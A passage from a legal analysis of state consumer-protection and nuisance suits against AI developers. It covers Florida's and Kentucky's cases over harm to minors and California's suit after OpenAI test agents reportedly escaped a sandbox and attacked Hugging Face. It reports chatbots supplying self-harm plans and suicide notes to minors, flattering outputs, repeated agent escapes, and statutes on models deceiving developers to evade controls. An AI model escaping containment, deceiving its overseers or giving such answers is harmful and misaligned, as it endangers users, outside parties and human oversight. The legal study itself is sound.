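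Florida alleges that people cannot avoid the harm because OpenAI makes no effort to tell them about it. The weakness in this argument is that a blunt warning on the home page might end the violation and leave the design unchanged. Florida would do better to argue that a warning does little for a child who already depends on the chatbot, and that the child's parents might never see it.

The state must also address ChatGPT's benefits. It asserts that the harms outweigh them and cites research linking heavy use to weaker critical thinking. But ChatGPT helps teenagers with schoolwork, and some who would never confide in an adult may get sensible advice from it. An order requiring OpenAI to check ages or handle conversations about suicide differently would preserve most of these benefits, although age checks would reduce adults' privacy somewhat. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering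 ChatGPT to minors at all, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A ban would be much harder to justify under the three-part test, because minors would lose all the benefits.

### Proving that the design caused the harm

A practice can be unfair if it is *likely* to cause substantial injury, so Florida does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused one particular girl's injury. Test conversations are useful evidence of that likelihood. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. ChatGPT also wrote suicide notes for a fictional 13-year-old. The tests are strong evidence that ChatGPT would produce dangerous answers, but much weaker evidence of how often real children receive or act on them.

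Florida relies heavily on the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Florida alleges, drawing on a California lawsuit against OpenAI, that the chatbot helped him plan his death and wrote his suicide note. Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI allegedly tested for one week instead of several months so that it could launch before a rival Google product.

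Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about an update from later in April, after Adam had died. A state that blames a death on a design feature would need to show that the feature was present at the time and that a safer version would probably have responded differently.

### Where the public-policy test helps

Florida may be able to avoid much of this analysis. Its complaint cites a 2014 appeals court decision for the three-part test, but it also cites a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision for the older public-policy test. Under the older test, a practice must offend established public policy and meet at least one other criterion, such as being oppressive or substantially injuring consumers. The state would not have to show under that test that parents could not have intervened, or that the harm outweighs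 the chatbots' help with schoolwork.

It would still have to identify an established policy. The most specific one in the complaint is COPPA, which is about data. Florida's law barring children under 14 from several social media platforms may be more relevant, since it protects 13-year-olds. A federal appeals court let the state enforce that law in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Teen Social Media Limits Revived in Free Speech Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI could respond that the legislature chose which services to restrict and did not include chatbots.

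### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

On January 8, 2026, five months before Florida's suit, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot-harm suit by a state. The company's product, Character.AI, lets people talk to real or fictional characters, some of which other users created.

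The facts in Kentucky's case against Character.AI suit a design theory better than those in Florida's case, because Character.AI's purpose is to imitate people. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that characters from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* attracted children, and that chatbots labeled as therapists gave minors mental-health advice. It also alleges that the founders knew the risks, because they had worked at Google on a similar model that Google decided not to release.

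Even so, Kentucky's main UDAP count is mostly about misleading safety claims and concealed risks. The few sentences on unfairness repeat the adjectives from the FTC's 1964 unfairness standard and assert that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm. Kentucky cites its privacy statutes as the public policy at stake. Like Florida, it has found a clearer policy on children's data than on their mental health. Each willful violation carries a penalty of up to $2,000.

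Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. A spokesperson said this went "much further than the law requires", according to Legal Reader. Kentucky alleges that children can still access these chats by entering a false birthdate and that the company could reverse the change at any time. The dispute affects the remedy, because a judge has less reason to order a change if the company has already made it and it works.

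Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) presents the case as a possible start to a wave of enforcement. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general had already written to more than a dozen technology companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. They warned that such outputs might violate state law and asked for a response by January 16, 2026, according to Bonifield's *State Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Their Chatbots May Violate State Laws*. The letter is good evidence that the broad reading has support in both parties, but it has no more legal force than the advisories.

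### The companies' defenses

Social-media companies have invoked Section 230 as a defense against private plaintiffs and states. It applies poorly to chatbots, because it covers only other people's content and the company's own model writes the replies. Character Technologies has a slightly better argument than OpenAI, since users create some of its characters, but its model still writes those characters' replies. Section 230 is even less likely to bar a claim about missing age checks, because that claim does not depend on the content of any particular message.

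The First Amendment is a more serious defense. Character Technologies and Google raised it in a private suit by Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024 after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system that powers a chatbot) are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Conway was criticizing the argument the companies had made, which left room for a better one later.

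OpenAI faces the same dispute in private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow has argued that the company cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. TikTok has raised the defense against a state, in Kentucky's suit over the app. In a suit over a chatbot, the strength of the defense should depend on what the state wants changed. An order about what ChatGPT may tell a teenager about dieting would directly restrict the content of its answers, while an order to turn off its memory of past conversations would not.

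OpenAI also argues in the shooting suits that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That matters in product-liability law. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project described the core issue in her case as whether the model behind Character.AI is a defective product. Consumer groups have endorsed a model bill that would settle the question by classifying chatbots as products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. OpenAI's argument could defeat Florida's two product-liability counts, but it should not help against the state's UDAP counts, because the UDAP statute covers services as well as goods.

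Finally, a company can argue that the user's own decision caused the injury. OpenAI told the court in one of the shooting suits that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense is weaker when the user is a child in distress who has told the chatbot about it, because the company has more reason to foresee what may happen. In the Kansas Attorney General's *Small State Big Impact* (2026), Kobach complains that technology companies "blame the child, parent, or consumer" when AI causes harm. In a UDAP case, a state can also focus on the risk to children generally and avoid a dispute over why one child acted.

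### What the courts have decided

The most relevant UDAP ruling is in Kentucky's case against TikTok, brought under the same statute the state later used against Character.AI. Kentucky alleges that infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and algorithmic recommendations exploit young people's vulnerabilities and drive compulsive use, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*. In February, the Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused to dismiss the case and rejected TikTok's First Amendment defense at that stage, according to WKMS's *Kentucky TikTok lawsuit calling app harmful to teens can move forward* (2026).

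The judge found that Kentucky had alleged enough facts to show that TikTok intentionally designed its platform to exploit young users, according to LEX 18's *Judge clears way for Kentucky AG's TikTok lawsuit to proceed*. This helps the design theory, since a design feature such as autoplay is not a false statement. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Kentucky still has to prove them. Kentucky also accused TikTok's executives of misrepresenting safety, so its case did not depend on the design theory alone. The Character.AI suit is before a different trial court, which does not have to follow the ruling.

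Florida's suit against OpenAI has so far produced a decision about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida asked to return to state court (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal court sent the case back in September 2026, holding that it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law and that "complete preemption" did not apply (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Complete preemption applies when federal law displaces a whole area of state law so thoroughly that courts treat even a state claim as federal.

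The remand settles only which court hears the case and leaves open whether Florida's theory is sound. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides the fourth count, because ordinary preemption is a separate defense. It can also argue that the other three UDAP counts fail under Florida law.

### Kansas's proposed chatbot law

Kansas's position is close to the supplement view. Singer and colleagues report that officials in Kobach's office think existing law generally reaches AI but may be harder to apply without new legislation. Kobach therefore backed SB 405, a bill that would have made it illegal to train a chatbot to simulate human relationships, form emotional bonds with users, pose as a health-care provider, or encourage suicide or isolation. His office said the bill would enhance its already broad UDAP powers.

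The bill would have made some cases much easier. If a company had trained its chatbot to form an emotional bond with the 13-year-old in Kobach's example, the state could have acted without weighing her injury against the chatbot's benefits. The bill would also have increased penalties. Kansas can already seek up to $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 if the consumer belongs to a protected group. The groups the office named include veterans, people over 60 and people with disabilities, but not children.

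A specific ban can also reach conduct that nobody meant to prohibit. At the committee hearing, Senator Bill Clifford, an ophthalmologist, asked about doctors who use avatars of themselves to answer questions on their websites. Kobach thought this would violate the bill as written if the doctor was not involved in the conversation, and suggested the committee could change the wording, according to Route Fifty's *Bill targets emotional, sometimes dangerous interactions between Kansans and artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the general statute, the state would have had to show that the avatar was deceptive or otherwise unlawful. SB 405 did not advance beyond that February 2026 hearing.

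## Dangerous development and harm to people who are not customers

When California sued OpenAI over a model the company had not yet released, at least eight states had already sued it over ChatGPT's effects on users and the public. In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face.

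California filed the complaint on November 16, 2026. It raises the question of whether a law best known for regulating sellers can govern how a company builds and tests a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The people at risk may never have dealt with the company.

### What California alleges

California brought the suit under its Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of its Civil Code, which lets public officials end a public nuisance. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, testing dangerous models without adequate protection, and creating a public nuisance. Any of these claims could succeed without the others.

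The claim about safeguards applies ordinary deception law to an unusual subject. California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running risky software. The state says the company actually broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The outcome will depend on what OpenAI promised, because a claim that it monitors its tests is much harder to prove false than a claim that its models cannot get out.

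California has a useful precedent for treating these assurances as commercial claims. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court allowed an Unfair Competition Law suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Like these assurances, those statements described how a company made its product. But a successful deception claim would not necessarily make OpenAI's testing safer, because the company could comply by describing its sandboxes more modestly.

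The claim about the testing itself would survive even if OpenAI had been completely honest. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments, and that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The complaint's introduction does not assign this conduct to the "unfair" or the "unlawful" branch of the statute. The state would face the unresolved split over what "unfair" means if it relied on the first branch, and would need another law that OpenAI had broken if it relied on the second.

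One candidate is California's computer-crime statute. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on that basis in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI could respond that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

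LASST relies on a 2026 California law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But removing that defense does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later, shortly before the attack. That is good evidence that OpenAI was careless, but weaker evidence that it acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

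In California, public nuisance covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people, whether or not they bought anything. It is not a consumer-protection claim. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

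A California appeals court applied nuisance law in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. That paint was already in many houses. OpenAI's agents have few known victims, so the state has to rely more on the threat of future harm. If it won only on nuisance, it could still get an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, but the ruling would not show how far UDAP statutes reach.

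California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). He added that most of the cases OpenAI had found were of low severity, with limited or no impact. OpenAI also says it has been transparent with Bonta's office. California alleges that it has not, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

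A company generally cannot defend a practice by showing that its competitors do the same thing, but Pusateri's point may still help OpenAI argue that escapes reflect the current limits of the technology. No court has ruled on the complaint.

### Florida's request to halt development

On September 28, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for a more drastic order, a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion also seeks to ban minors from using ChatGPT and to prohibit collecting young children's data without parental consent, misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

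The motion is part of the Florida Attorney General's June lawsuit, which seeks to enforce the state's UDAP statute and end an alleged public nuisance. Those claims fit the requests about ChatGPT much better than the request about new models. Of the ten practices in Florida's main unfairness count, only inadequate safety testing comes close to covering how OpenAI develops a model before release. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, but a court will normally ask whether the state is likely to win the claims it has brought, so Florida may need to amend its complaint.

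Florida also argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed what the state is asking for: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This argument is stronger rhetorically than legally, because a company can support a rule that slows the whole industry and still oppose an order that slows only that company. Supporting such a rule is also not an admission of a UDAP violation.

The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). After Florida filed the motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. A voluntary pause might make an injunction seem less urgent, but OpenAI can decide when to end the pause.

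Other states have taken more cautious steps. Fifteen have sent OpenAI a joint letter, and Alabama has issued a subpoena. A subpoena can force a company to hand over information, but it does not establish that the company broke the law.

### Is internal testing "trade or commerce"?

Many UDAP statutes apply only to conduct in "trade or commerce." Florida defines the phrase as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing a good, service or other thing of value. A company that runs an unreleased model on its own computers is not obviously doing any of these. If testing counted as trade or commerce because the company hopes to sell the model eventually, almost every internal decision would count too.

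The best reply is that a company's internal practices can be part of how it conducts its trade. In *Wyndham*, the hotel chain's unfair practice was poor security on its computer network. The comparison is imperfect because Wyndham's guests were customers who had given it their card details. Florida would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI used the same weak testing for models it later sold.

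The problem is much smaller in California because the Unfair Competition Law applies to a "business act or practice", and testing future products is a routine part of an AI developer's business. Massachusetts also has fairly broad language, which covers trade or commerce that "directly or indirectly" affects the state's people.

### Do injured outsiders count as consumers?

The federal three-part test requires substantial injury "to consumers." Hugging Face is a business, and it had not bought the models that attacked it. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, the patients might have had no dealings with OpenAI.

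*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is a good precedent for the states. Neovi ran a website that let people create and send checks, and fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers' bank accounts. A federal appeals court held the company liable for an unfair practice, although many of the victims had never used the website. The court also rejected the argument that only the fraudsters had caused the harm, because Neovi had built the service without adequately checking who controlled each account. Causation should be easier to prove against OpenAI, whose own agents carried out the attack.

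Still, the victims in *Neovi* were ordinary consumers of banking services. A state that follows *Neovi* could probably cover hospital patients, but it would have more trouble covering a foreign government's database. The avoidability requirement is easy to meet when the victims are outsiders, since they cannot read a warning or switch to another product. California similarly argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments.

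Such a case would be difficult to bring in New York after the state's March 2026 amendment, which removed language that counted injury to people other than consumers. California's attorney general sues on behalf of the People and does not have to identify an injured customer. Private plaintiffs in California must have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna.

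### When does a possible catastrophe become a "likely" injury?

The FTC's 1980 policy statement excludes "merely speculative" harm, but under one of its footnotes, an injury can be substantial if a practice "raises a significant risk of concrete harm." *Neovi* repeated that language. Neither source gives a formula for combining the size of a harm with its probability.

**Illustration (hypothetical figures).** Suppose a test has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Its expected cost is:

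$10,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $1,000,000

A practice that was certain to take $1 from each of a million people would have the same expected cost as the test. It would probably count as substantial injury, because the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The test, however, would most likely cause no loss at all. Neither the FTC's statement nor *Neovi* establishes whether a court should treat the two alike.

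The answer also depends on what the court counts as the practice. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 escapes independently carried the hypothetical 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 0.8%, and the expected cost would be $80 million. A state would therefore do better to challenge the whole testing program than to challenge a single test.

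Federal authorities have disagreed about whether a practice can be unfair when the harm it risks is severe but unlikely. In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical-testing company with poor data security, the FTC said it can be if the potential injury is large enough. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the FTC's order and doubted that the word "likely" in the FTC's statute could cover something improbable. The court threw out the order in 2018 on other grounds, leaving the question open.

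California's best reply is that it can base its case on the attack on Hugging Face, which has already happened, rather than on a possible catastrophe. It can cite the other escapes as evidence that more attacks are likely. If, as OpenAI claims, most incidents had little impact, their frequency is weak evidence of a coming disaster. But the attacks alone could be enough for a court to require better containment.

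Plaintiffs who rely on the disaster itself have a harder task. On November 12, four nonprofits sued five frontier developers under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly." That estimate covers AI as a whole, so a court cannot use it to calculate how much risk comes from one company's next model.

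### Can a judge weigh a frontier model's benefits against its risks?

The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the suit, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research on more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). A judge would have to weigh the medicine, science and economic growth that future models might bring against risks that experts estimate very differently. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is much more difficult. People who hold the narrow reading would go further and leave the decision to a legislature.

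California's complaint acknowledges that AI may produce scientific breakthroughs and benefit consumers, but it attacks the lack of safeguards during development. The judge could therefore weigh the cost of better containment against the attacks it would prevent, without deciding whether frontier models are worth having.

OpenAI has a reasonable response to part of this. To find out how dangerous a model is, a developer may need to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because otherwise the test may measure the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. But this does not justify an insecure sandbox, since a model without safeguards needs, if anything, stronger containment.

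Any order would also have to be precise. The appeals court threw out the FTC's LabMD order because it required a "reasonable" security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order to test models "safely" could fail for the same reason. A state court could more easily enforce an order to keep test systems off the internet, or to suspend testing after an escape until an outside reviewer had checked the repairs. Florida's request for "independent guardrails" would need similar detail.

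### What the frontier statutes require in advance

Three states have passed laws specifically for large frontier developers. The New York and Illinois entries below draw on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
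| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws avoid most of the difficulties above. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, so the state does not have to prove that testing is commerce or that the victims are consumers. Regular reports would also give officials information that California says it could not get from OpenAI by subpoena.

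But the duties have gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack caused neither, as far as anyone has reported. It might still qualify under another provision, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. That provision applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

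SB 53 also lets developers choose most of their own safety measures and does not specify how secure a sandbox must be. A judge in a UDAP suit could order a particular fix, but the order would bind only one company and would usually come after something had gone wrong. OpenAI could object that California has already considered and rejected stricter rules. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safeguards before training their largest models. The state has a good answer in *Cel-Tech*, where the California Supreme Court distinguished between conduct that the law permits and conduct that it merely fails to prohibit. Only permitted conduct gets a safe harbor from the Unfair Competition Law, so the veto does not make careless testing lawful.

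The new laws also make deception cases easier to bring. Once a developer publishes its framework, an attorney general can compare each commitment with the company's records. If a framework promises to halt testing after an escape and the company continues testing, the promise was arguably misleading. The FTC has long brought similar cases over broken promises in privacy policies, which few customers read. The state might still have to show that the promise mattered to someone's decision. That would be easier with a business deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents into its systems than with a teenager using ChatGPT for homework. A developer might respond with vaguer promises, but SB 53 limits this by specifying what a framework must address.

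SB 53 itself bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and penalizes large developers that do not follow their frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general might still want to use the "unlawful" branch because it would allow an injunction as well as a penalty. This should generally be possible, since remedies under the Unfair Competition Law normally add to those in other statutes.

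It is less certain that private plaintiffs could sue over violations of SB 53. Only the attorney general can recover the law's civil penalties, and a company could argue that the legislature wanted to leave all enforcement to public officials. But California courts have often let private plaintiffs base claims on statutes they could not enforce directly, unless the legislature clearly barred such claims, as it did in the state's consumer privacy act. SB 53 expressly limits only who can recover penalties, so a nonprofit that had lost money or property would have a reasonable argument for seeking an injunction.
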